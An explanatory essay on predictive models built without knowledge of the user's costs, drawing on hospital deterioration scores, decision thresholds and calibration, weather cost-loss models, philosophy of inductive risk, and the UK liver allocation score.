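# Predictions built without knowing the user's utility function: the separation between model designers and decision-makers

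## Who builds a prediction, who acts on it, and what each knows

A predictive model takes data about a case and estimates something nobody yet knows, such as whether a patient will survive the week, whether a borrower will repay, or when the rains will start. The person or organisation that designs and trains the model (the builder) is often not the one that acts on the estimate (the user, or decision-maker). A builder can learn a lot about how often patients of a certain kind get worse, but usually does not know the user's utility function, which assigns a number to how good each combination of action and outcome would be for that user.

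The builder of a prediction does not always need to know the user's values, because a user who receives an accurate probability can combine it with those values themselves. But builders also choose which event to predict, how heavily to penalise each error in training and sometimes the threshold for an alarm. Any of these choices can reflect a judgement about what matters that the user never made.

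### One risk score, from vendor to patient

Epic Systems, an American company, supplies hospitals with electronic health records and with predictive models that run inside them. Its Deterioration Index, released in 2017 and now used at hundreds of hospitals, scores each inpatient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk that the patient will soon need more intensive care or die. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) explain in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* that Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers them to many.

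Epic knows what data its deterioration model was trained on, but outsiders mostly do not. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a validation study from the University of Michigan's hospital system, reports that the company has not published the model's structure or parameters. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023), which tested the score in eight Midwestern hospitals, reports that detailed demographics of the training patients are not public either. Epic lets each hospital decide which scores count as medium and high risk. The studies that Patel and colleagues collected used cut-offs of 41, 54, 60 and 69.

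The hospital knows its staffing and what it can do for a patient who is getting worse. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) reports that when Stanford Hospital adopted the score, its clinicians wanted 6 to 18 hours' warning. They thought that less than six hours would be too late for an effective response. Epic's validation had used no such time lag, so the hospital retested the score on 6,232 admissions with the lag built in. It settled on a cut-off of 65, at which about one in five flagged patients went on to need a rapid response team or a transfer to intensive care.

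Nurses and doctors on the ward see a flag and the words "1 in 5 chance", but not the score itself. They then hold a short meeting with a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the hospital told staff to consider preventive steps but did not require any particular one. Staff can examine the patient, which the model cannot do. But they see alerts one patient at a time, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that this leaves them unable to judge whether the predicted risks are accurate across a population.

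Only the patient can say what the outcomes are worth, and patients disagree. Donaldson, Keywood and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive care decision‐making, survival and dying well*, asked 26 former intensive care patients what chance of survival would make them willing to go through it again. The median answer was 30%. The middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 50%, and the extremes were 1% and 90%. One person would refuse whatever the chance. The sample is small and includes only survivors, but the answers vary widely, and nobody at Epic could learn them from a hospital record.

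### Why the roles stay apart

One reason different people build predictions and act on them is that the two jobs require different skills. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, observe that data scientists and engineers usually build the model, while doctors, bank managers or product managers make the decisions, often in another department or company. Their goals also differ: a builder tries to make predictions accurate, while a bank manager wants profitable loans. They propose separate duties for each role, partly because builders often lack the contextual information and the competence to settle the value questions.

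The separation between builder and decision-maker grows when one model serves many customers. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, imagine a company that offers one skin-disease model to many healthcare providers. The providers have different treatments available and different views of which mistakes are most harmful, and even for a single provider, the harm from a mistake changes when a new treatment arrives. A builder who asked every customer for a utility function would get many incompatible answers, some of which would soon be out of date.

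Hospitals often use predictive models built by other organizations. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that, in a 2025 survey, 74% of US hospitals using predictive AI had models from their records vendor, 68% had models from other companies, and about 55% had developed their own. Many used more than one of these sources. Hospitals do not always evaluate the models they adopt. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 70.7% of adopting hospitals in 2024 evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models, and 56.9% evaluated bias.

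A forecaster may not know users' payoffs even when their interests align. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) models a forecaster whose only goal is to raise farmers' payoffs, but who does not know those payoffs because they depend on each farmer's circumstances.

A further difficulty in medicine is that the utility function may not exist yet. Bundorf and Polyakova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, separate prediction (how likely each outcome is under each treatment) from preferences (how much the patient values each outcome). They argue that many patients have no well-formed preferences about treatment outcomes until a clinician helps them work these out. Many older people put a high value on staying alive, while others rate permanent dependency as worse than death. *Admission to intensive care*,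 a 2026 article on shared decisions for the very old, concludes that patients with comparable prognoses may warrant different levels of care.

Law also keeps some decisions away from builders. Judges decide what happens to a defendant, not the makers of the COMPAS reoffending score. In 2016, the US Congress excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets that exclusion for industry. One condition, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that professionals can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. A vendor that wants to avoid device regulation therefore has a reason to leave the decision to the clinician.

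Under European law, the legal status of a prediction can depend on how its user acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes the probability that a person will meet payment commitments, and banks decide on the loans. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the German court that referred the case had said that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". On those facts, the agency was close to making the bank's decision, even though the two were separate organisations.

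Makers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, know even less than Epic, which at least chose one kind of event and one kind of patient. They do not know which outcome a user will ask about, for whom, or what action the user is considering. Richwine and colleagues found generative AI in 77% of US hospitals, and 85% of those hospitals had tools from third parties. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 article on evaluating healthcare AI, argues that general-purpose evaluation is a mistake even for general-purpose models, because clinical needs, data and definitions of benefit vary between settings.

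### Notation and expected utility

Write x for the features of a case (a patient's pulse, age and laboratory results), y for the outcome, and a for the user's action. Take the simplest case, where y is 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 if not. The model turns x into p, its estimate of the probability that y = 1. The utility u(a, y) is the value to the user of having taken action a when the outcome turns out to be y. The expected utility of an action is then

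EU(a) = p · u(a, 1) + (1 − p) · u(a, 0)

and a user who follows standard decision theory picks the action with the highest value. Here are invented utilities for a ward that must decide whether to call a specialist team early:

| | Patient deteriorates (y = 1) | Patient stays stable (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Call the team | −40 | −5 |
| Wait | −100 | 0 |

With p = 0.2, the figure that Stanford's staff see, calling the team has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × (−5) = −12. Waiting has 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20, so the ward should call. Suppose a second hospital has only one such team, so a needless call there has a utility of −20 instead of −5. Calling then has an expected utility of −24, and waiting, still at −20, is better. The right action differs between the hospitals even though the probability is the same, because each has its own cut-off, which can be calculated from its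 utilities with a short formula.

The builder supplies the predicted probability p, and the user supplies the utility function u. Zhao and colleagues note that if p always equalled the true probability, the builder's ignorance of u would not harm any user. Real predictions are never that accurate, so it matters how they differ from the true probabilities.

The equation is also limited because it uses the same p for both actions. This assumes that calling the team can change how bad a deterioration is, but not whether it happens. A farmer can safely make that kind of assumption about the weather, but a doctor often can't, because treatment can change whether the outcome occurs.

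### Terms for judging a prediction

A loss function assigns a number to how bad each error is. In the first hospital, the loss compared with the better action is 60 points for waiting when the patient deteriorates and 5 for a needless call. Builders also use loss functions to train models, but they generally pick a standard one that isn't based on any ward's staffing. Post-processing means using the user's own losses to turn a finished prediction into an action, without retraining the model. Both hospitals above did this when they chose different actions based on the same prediction, p = 0.2.

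A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies. Of 100 patients given a 20% risk, about 20 should deteriorate; if only 10 do, the model overstates the risk. Byrd and colleagues found that the Deterioration Index consistently overestimated risk. But calibration alone does not make a model useful. Patients deteriorated in 10.3% of the hospital stays in the study, and a model that gave every patient a 10.3% risk would be calibrated on average but would not help anyone decide which patient to visit first.

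The second quality, discrimination, is how well a model ranks people who will have the outcome above those who will not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not. Suppose two patients who deteriorate score 70 and 40, and two who stay stable score 50 and 20. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Halving all four scores would change every stated risk but not the AUROC, so a good AUROC is not evidence of calibration. Byrd and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.759 for the Deterioration Index when they counted every score and 0.685 when they used only the highest score from each stay.

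Sensitivity and specificity describe a model at a particular cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the cut-off flags, and specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that it does not flag. In the Minnesota data, about 70 of every 10,000 scores were followed by a deterioration within 12 hours. A cut-off of 37.4 had a sensitivity of 50.2% and a specificity of 84.5%, so it caught about 35 of the 70 and raised about 1,540 false alarms. Raising the cut-off to 68.3 reduced the false alarms to about 50 but caught only five or six of the 70. Which cut-off is better depends on how bad a false alarm is and how bad a miss is, and the model contains no information about either.

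A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the true probability. The standard example is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the reported probability, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the true probability is 0.2, a forecaster who reports 0.2 expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 0.1 gives 0.17, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25. The plain distance between p and y is not a proper scoring rule, because reporting 0.2 gives an expected penalty of 0.32 while reporting 0 gives only 0.2, so the forecaster does better by reporting no risk at all. Proper scoring rules reward reporting the true probability only as long as the report does not itself affect the outcome.

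### Three kinds of ignorance

The designer's ignorance of how the user weighs errors does the least harm, at least in principle, because a hospital with a well-calibrated probability can apply its own weights. Epic cannot know whether a hospital considers a missed deterioration twelve times as bad as a false alarm, like the first hospital above, or three times as bad, like the second.

Not knowing which actions are open to the user is a more basic problem than not knowing the user's weights, because it affects what is worth predicting at all. Stanford objected to Epic's validation because a perfectly accurate forecast of an event two hours away might still have left the ward with nothing useful to do. Users can also misjudge what is worth predicting. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) shows how a decision-maker who lists the outcomes for an expert to assess can miss an important consideration,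 and then choose badly based on an honest forecast.

The builder may also not know how the user will respond to the prediction. Some farmers in the monsoon study took the probabilities at face value because they assumed the forecaster had already allowed for local information. SCHUFA's banks nearly always followed a low score. On Stanford's wards, the response seems to have changed the outcome the model predicts. Gallo and colleagues compared patients just above and just below the cut-off of 65 and estimated that the alert and the meeting it triggered lowered the risk of a rapid response call, cardiac arrest or intensive care transfer by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and they found no significant fall in deaths. If it is roughly right, anyone who later tested the score on those wards would count some patients the alert had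 helped as false alarms.

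## How a probability lets each user apply their own costs

When a builder reports a calibrated probability, each user can act once it reaches a personal cut-off, which depends only on that user's costs.

### From four costs to a cut-off

A user who must either act or not act faces four possible results. Acting on a patient who has the disease is a true positive, and acting on one who does not is a false positive. Leaving a patient with the disease alone is a false negative, and leaving a healthy one alone is a true negative. Write C_TP, C_FP, C_FN and C_TN for the four costs, where a cost is a utility with the sign reversed. If the probability of disease is p, the expected costs are

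acting: p · C_TP + (1 − p) · C_FP

not acting: p · C_FN + (1 − p) · C_TN

Acting is better when the first line is smaller than the second. Collecting the terms in p on one side and those in 1 − p on the other gives

p · (C_FN − C_TP) > (1 − p) · (C_FP − C_TN)

The left side is the chance of disease times what acting saves a sick patient. The right side is the chance of no disease times the harm that acting does to a healthy one. The cut-off t is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

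t = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN)

If B is the benefit, C_FN − C_TP, and H is the harm, C_FP − C_TN, this simplifies to t = 1/(1 + B/H). Because t depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, a user doesn't have to assign a value to each of the four outcomes. They can instead say how many unnecessary interventions they would accept for each necessary one.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through the formula for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Their costs are rough percentages of patients who die or suffer severe illness:

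| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | 15 (some patients do badly despite early detection) | 5 (complications of needless surgery) |
| Do not operate | 95 (late diagnosis, treatment by non-specialists) | 0 (an ultrasound scan, which is very safe) |

The cut-off is 5/(5 + 95 − 15 − 0) = 5/85, or about 6%. Among 100 women with a 6% risk, operating on all of them saves 6 × 80 = 480 points for the 6 with cancer and loses 94 × 5 = 470 for the 94 with benign tumours, so it is just worth doing even though most of the tumours are benign.

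Wynants and colleagues point out that a false positive is more costly where waiting lists are long, because it delays treatment for patients who need it. If a second hospital sets that cost at 20 instead of 5, its cut-off is 20/(20 + 80) = 20%. A woman with a predicted risk of 10% should then have surgery at the first hospital, where the expected cost is 6 with surgery and 9.5 without it. She should not have surgery at the second, where the expected cost of operating is 19.5 and that of not operating is still 9.5. A very cautious patient might prefer a lower cut-off. Wynants and colleagues suggest 1% as a lower bound for someone averse to risk, which means accepting 99 needless operations to find one cancer.

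The formula also explains why the two wards disagreed about calling a specialist team at a predicted risk of 20%. Their utilities give cut-offs of 7.7% and 25%.

Readers can also work backwards from a published cut-off to the relative costs it implies. American heart guidelines of 2013 suggested considering statins from a ten-year risk of 7.5%. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) notes that this cut-off implies that missing a future case is about 12 times as bad as treating someone who would have stayed well. A cut-off of 50% implies that the two mistakes are equally bad.

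Calibration makes the rule work for every user at once. If 10% of the women given a 10% risk really have cancer, the expected costs in the formula are the average costs in that group, whatever the four numbers are. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) give the general result that, with full calibration, no rule for turning predictions into actions beats trusting the predictions, for any utility function. This result covers only rules that use the same predictions, so a better model could still help everyone.

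### Weather forecasts and treatment thresholds

Meteorologists had a version of this rule long before ADNEX. In their cost-loss model, a user can pay C for protection or risk losing L if bad weather comes. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, dates the model to work by Ångström in 1922, citing a later paper by Liljas and Murphy. C_TP and C_FP both equal C because protection costs the same whatever the weather, while C_FN is L and C_TN is zero. The formula then reduces to t = C/L. A user whose precautions cost a tenth of the possible loss should take them once the probability of bad weather reaches 10%.

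Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier (1955) with showing that this rule minimises long-run expense. Carter also saw that most forecasts at the time imposed a 50% cut-off on everyone, because they gave no probability and predicted only rain or no rain, whichever was likelier. The user with a 10% cut-off would hear "no rain" on a day with a 30% chance of it, and would wrongly leave the crop or the concrete uncovered. Anyone given the probability can recover the yes-or-no forecast by checking whether it exceeds 50%. If the probabilities are calibrated, then, no user of this kind loses by receiving them, and those with cut-offs far from 50% have the most to gain. When Carter applied the strategies to rain forecasts for Boston from 1967, acting at C/L was the cheapest for most, but not all, values of the ratio.

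In medicine, the idea came from two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Their 1975 model gives the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates this probability as 1/(1 + B/H), the same expression as above.

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of ordering a test first, which produces two cut-offs. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests and acts on the result in between. Both cut-offs depend on the test's reliability and risks, as well as on the benefits and risks of treatment. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan) later found a flaw in their derivation, which assumes that a test has one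 fixed sensitivity and specificity. Many tests give a graded result, and the best point at which to call it positive varies with the patient's risk before testing. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is, so doctors test too little.

### Calibration for the people concerned

Separating the builder from the user is harmless only under several conditions. The probability must be calibrated for the people the user deals with, and must concern the outcome the user cares about. Costs must depend only on the action and the outcome. The user must know what the treatment does, have the capacity to treat everyone above the cut-off, and be able to state the costs.

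Calibration is never perfect, and a model that is well calibrated on its training population may be poorly calibrated elsewhere. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that the calculator published with the 2013 heart guidelines substantially overestimates risk. As a result, some people receive statins even though their real risk is below 7.5%, the threshold the guidelines set by weighing benefit against harm.

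*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives two checks for whether a model is worth following at a cut-off t. Treating the flagged patients is better than treating nobody only if more than a share t of them have the event. Leaving the rest untreated is better than treating everybody only if less than a share t of the rest have the event. Overestimated risks tend to violate the first condition, mostly at high cut-offs, and underestimated risks tend to violate the second, mostly at low cut-offs. Underestimated risks are therefore the greater concern for a user with ADNEX's 6% cut-off.

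The same miscalibration can be harmless to one user and harmful to another. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change any of their decisions. Someone with a cut-off of 30% carries an umbrella on the "40%" days, even though the true chance of rain is below their cut-off. A builder who doesn't know the users can still limit their losses by reducing the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. The paper defines a measure of the most any user could lose through miscalibration, and with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, it is never more than twice that gap.

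A probability that is calibrated for everyone the model scores can still mislead a user who has information the model lacks. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes this point about doctors, who may notice things that are missing from the record. Suppose 100 women each have a predicted risk of 10%, and ten do have cancer. A surgeon finds some physical sign in 20 of them, eight of whom have cancer. The risk is then 40% with the sign and 2.5% without it. If the surgeon operates at any risk above 6% and relies on the model alone, all 100 women will have surgery, including the 80 without the sign, whose risk is below the cut-off. The model's 10% is correct as an average over the 100 women, but the surgeon needs a probability that takes account of both the model's data and the sign.

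### Adjusting the cut-off when the probability may be wrong

A user with good records of past outcomes can often correct for miscalibration without changing the model. If patients with a stated risk of 12% turn out to have a real risk of 7.5%, a doctor with a 7.5% cut-off can act when the stated risk is 12% or higher. Mishra and colleagues show that, for a score that ranks people correctly, moving the cut-off has the same effect for that user as recalibrating the score. Their result also implies that a single user needs calibration only at their cut-off, while a builder serving many unknown users needs it across the whole range.

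*Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* applies the same idea to weather. Each user takes the cut-off that would have served them best on past forecasts, so the probabilities don't need to be calibrated. The weakness is that this relies on past performance being a fair guide to the next season, or to the next hospital.

Often the user has no such records and knows only roughly how far off the predictions might be. For this case, Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, look for the cut-off that minimizes the worst-case regret, where regret is what the user loses compared with the best cut-off in hindsight. Suppose that, with the 6% cut-off for ovarian surgery, any stated risk could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. A woman with a stated risk of 4% then has a real risk between 0 and 14%. The loss from a wrong decision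 is proportional to the distance between the real risk and the cut-off. Her real risk could be up to 8 points above the cut-off, but only 6 points below it, because a risk can't be less than zero. To minimize the worst-case regret, the surgeon should therefore operate, even though 4% is below the cut-off.

The two possible regrets are equal at a stated risk of 2%, which becomes the new cut-off. In general, if predictions may be off by α, a cut-off t between α/2 and α becomes 2t − α. If t is below α/2, the user should act on everyone. The same adjustment applies in reverse near 100%. Cut-offs between α and 1 − α stay the same, because errors in either direction are then equally large. The hospital with the 20% cut-off should therefore keep it.

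Rothblum and Yona tried this on trial data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. They trained a model without telling it which patients had suffered hypoxia (a lack of oxygen) by the time of admission. The model was well calibrated overall but much less so for patients with hypoxia. For that group, following the model was worse at some cut-offs than having no model. Adjusting the cut-offs for an assumed average error of 20 points effectively removed that harm.

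But assuming large errors made the model much less useful when it was trained on more data. Planning for the single largest error, rather than the average one, also often made decisions worse, because the largest errors were among the few high-risk patients. The method helps users who know roughly how wrong the model is, and those users already have much of the information they need to correct it.

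Full calibration is harder to achieve when a model predicts more than two outcomes, as ADNEX does in separating benign tumours from four classes of malignant ones. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, so Kiyani and colleagues look at users who have a weaker guarantee. Their user considers every set of true frequencies consistent with the guarantee and chooses the rule with the best expected utility in the worst case. A user with full calibration takes the forecast at face value, while a user with no guarantee ignores it and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. With a guarantee between these extremes, the user acts on a more pessimistic version of the forecast. In tests on two datasets, this rule did better than taking the forecast at face value when the data changed in ways consistent with the guarantee, and lost little utility when the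 data did not change.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that the pessimism is unnecessary even when forecasts fall well short of full calibration, as long as they are right on average across the cases in which the user would take each action. Those cases depend on the user's costs, so the builder must either know the costs or provide the guarantee for many possible users at once.

### Costs, treatments and capacity

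The formula assigns the same cost to every false positive, but needless surgery is more dangerous for a frail woman than for a fit one. If the cost of complications for a frail woman is 20 rather than 5, her cut-off is 20%, not 6%. A surgeon who knows her can allow for this, but a hospital that applies one cut-off to everybody will operate on some frail women who would do better without surgery.

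Costs can also depend on what has already happened. Carter describes a business with too little capital to survive a run of weather losses, which therefore has good reason to protect itself more often than C/L implies. Richardson also lists as a limitation that the cost-loss user cares only about average long-run expense, and addresses it by replacing money with utility.

Changing the cut-off can't fix a model that predicts the wrong event. For example, a surgeon who would treat ADNEX's four classes of cancer differently can't choose a treatment from the total risk of malignancy alone, however well calibrated it is.

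Many treatments are meant to prevent the event that the model predicts, unlike surgery, which does not change whether a tumour was malignant. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that for these treatments the classic formula counts the event twice, once in the probability and again in the utilities. Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot and may have another. Anticoagulant drugs make a second clot less likely but can cause serious bleeding. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the patient should take the drug when the risk of a clot without it exceeds H/R, where H is the added risk of a bleed and R is the share of clots that the drug prevents. With H at 3% and R at 80%, the cut-off is 3.75%. If the drug prevents only 30% of clots, the cut-off rises to 10%. A patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot should double either figure. A user who doesn't know R cannot calculate the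 cut-off, even with a perfect prediction and a clear view of how bad each outcome would be. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) similarly extends Pauker and Kassirer's threshold to treatments that sometimes fail.

A personal cut-off works even less well when operations are scarce. Suppose the formula recommends surgery for 30 women, all with risks above 6%, but the hospital can perform only ten operations a week. Operating on a woman with an 8% risk may mean turning away one with a 40% risk, so the decision must take into account what the second woman loses. If surgery would help every woman with cancer equally, the hospital should take the ten with the highest risks. The effective cut-off is then the tenth woman's risk, which changes every week. Raising the cost of a false positive, as in the example with waiting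 lists, allows for the average delay but not for who else is waiting today. Probabilities are still useful, but only to someone who can see all the patients' figures together. Stanford's ward staff could not make that comparison because they receive alerts one patient at a time.

Users may not know their own costs. Wynants and colleagues observe that reliable figures are rare and may not hold in another country or a later year, and that doctors' valuations tend to differ from patients'. Expert bodies also disagree. After the 2013 guidelines lowered the cut-offs for preventing heart disease, another American panel raised them. It is easier to estimate a range for the largest number of unnecessary operations someone would accept to find one cancer. A range of 16 to 99 puts the cut-off between 1% and 6%, which settles the decision for a woman with a 10% risk but not for one with a 3% risk. Without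 even a rough range, people tend to fall back on a statistical default, such as the cut-off that misclassifies the fewest patients. For ADNEX, that was 31%, which counts a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation.

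## Choosing the outcome to predict, and whether the choice can be neutral

A calibrated probability lets users apply their own utility function only if it concerns the outcome they care about. Someone, usually the builder, must choose the outcome to predict before training begins. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can leave value judgements to others by reporting only probabilities. Their arguments help identify which choices a builder can leave to users.

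### The dispute from Rudner to Betz

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted far more certainty that a drug did not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

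Under the cut-off formula, if releasing a poisonous batch of a drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, a batch should be at least 99.9% likely to be safe before anyone sells it. If selling faulty buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, an 80% chance that they are good is enough.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, so they do not need to accept or reject it themselves. Jeffrey also thought Rudner had given scientists an impossible task, because nobody can foresee every use of a result. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for vaccinating animals but not children, so no single standard of proof suits both. Carter objected to yes-or-no rain forecasts for the same reason.

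Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and must again decide that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. Rudner's objection still partly applies to people who build predictive models, because they must decide when a model has been tested enough to release, and that depends on how harmful its errors would be. But reporting probabilities greatly limits the harm, because an error in a stated risk changes a user's decision only if the user's cut-off lies between the stated risk and the true one.

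Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) moved the dispute to an earlier stage of research, when data are classified. It examines studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same liver slides three times and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were hard to classify. A pathologist who worries more about missing a carcinogen than about needless regulation has a reason to call a borderline slide malignant, and one with the opposite worry has a reason to call it benign. Anyone who later calculates a probability of cancer from those counts relies on the pathologist's choice and cannot undo it by changing the probability cut-off for acting. Douglas allows values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not to serve as evidence.

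Builders make similar choices when they prepare training data, such as which events count as a deterioration. A defender of Jeffrey could ask for every version. With the rat slides, that means three counts and three probabilities, which a reader can easily compare. But ten separate yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 versions of a model, more than any hospital will compare.

Gregor Betz, in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), proposed the simpler solution of claiming less. Scientists who are unsure of a 12% risk can report a range of 5% to 20%, or only that the outcome is possible, and they can state the assumptions behind a result. With enough hedging, their claims become as secure as the everyday facts that people accept without weighing the consequences of error. Betz's motive is political, since he thinks experts in a democracy should not settle public goals by building them into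 their findings. But weaker claims are less useful. A user with a 30% cut-off can make a decision from a range of 5% to 20%, but a user with a 10% cut-off cannot, so a builder deciding how far to hedge still needs some idea of who the users are.

Betz defends the neutrality of findings, not of the questions that scientists choose to ask, and most defenders of value-free science accept that values guide those questions. That concession matters a lot for a predictive model. Suppose two patients both have a 90% chance of being alive in five years, but one can then expect to live another 30 years and the other only five. The prediction can be accurate, calibrated and properly hedged, yet any decision rule based only on this prediction must treat the two patients alike, because the number is the same for both. Jeffrey's division of labour works for weighing errors, but a user cannot recover from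 the prediction an outcome that the builder left out.

### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, has used a prediction to decide which adults to offer many of the country's donated livers. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals considered for the scheme. Giving livers to the patients in greatest need keeps deaths on the waiting list low, but the sickest may not live long after the operation. Giving them to the patients who will live longest afterwards gets the most years of life from each organ, but favours people who could have waited. The third goal is to give livers to the patients for whom a transplant would make the largest difference. The charity notes that the three goals cannot all be given equal weight because each would lead to a different patient being chosen.

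According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group formed in 2013 looked for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later, the group recommended the difference, which the scheme calls transplant benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the UK judges any national scheme by survival from registration rather than from the operation. Survival measured from the operation would leave out everyone who died waiting.

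When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible patient from 16 characteristics of the patient and six of the donor. One statistical model, M1, estimates survival on the waiting list without a transplant. Another, M2, estimates survival with this particular liver. Both count only the next five years:

TBS = ∫₀^τ S₂(t) dt − ∫₀^τ S₁(t) dt, with τ = 5 years

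Here S₂(t) is the probability of being alive at time t with the transplant, and S₁(t) is the probability without it. Each integral is the expected number of days alive within the five years, so neither can exceed 1,826. A recipient who lives another 40 years and one who dies just after the fifth anniversary contribute the same amount.

The patient with the highest score is offered the liver first. Surgeons can decline the offer, but Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that doctors could not override the score and patients could not appeal. A user with different values therefore could not correct for the choice of outcome at a later step.

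The scheme uses waiting time instead of the score to rank people who need a transplant for conditions that carry less risk of death. Its builders thus recognised that expected survival was the wrong measure for this group. For each liver that reaches this stage, the computer has a 10% chance of picking the group's list.

### What the five-year horizon does to younger patients

A 2024 modelling study applied the score to patients who had attended Scotland's liver transplant unit in Edinburgh since 2002. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. These are the median predictions, in days:

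| Age | Survival without a transplant | Survival with a transplant | Transplant Benefit Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,317 |
| 25 to 49 | 861 | 1,573 | 706 |

The older patients' median score is nearly twice as high, although both groups had a median UKELD of 56. UKELD is the usual British measure of severity and is based on blood tests. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent, to reach that score.

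Subtracting the medians gives a benefit of 1,336 days for the older group and 712 for the younger, a gap of 624 days. (These figures differ slightly from the median scores because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.) Of that gap, 598 days come from survival without a transplant and only 26 from survival with one. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85% of recipients survive for five years, so almost everyone appears to do equally well after the operation within that period. As a result, the score mostly measures need, although it was meant to combine need with benefit.

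If later years counted, the ranking would reverse whenever the transplant gave the younger patient at least 624 days (about 1.7 years) more life after the fifth anniversary than it gave the older one. That seems likely for many pairs, but not all. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who did and did not receive a transplant over a longer period. The gain in survival was 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. On these figures, a longer horizon removes most of the advantage of people in their sixties without putting the youngest adults first. The comparison still counts survival only up to a fixed point, and the people who did not receive a transplant may have differed from recipients in other ways.

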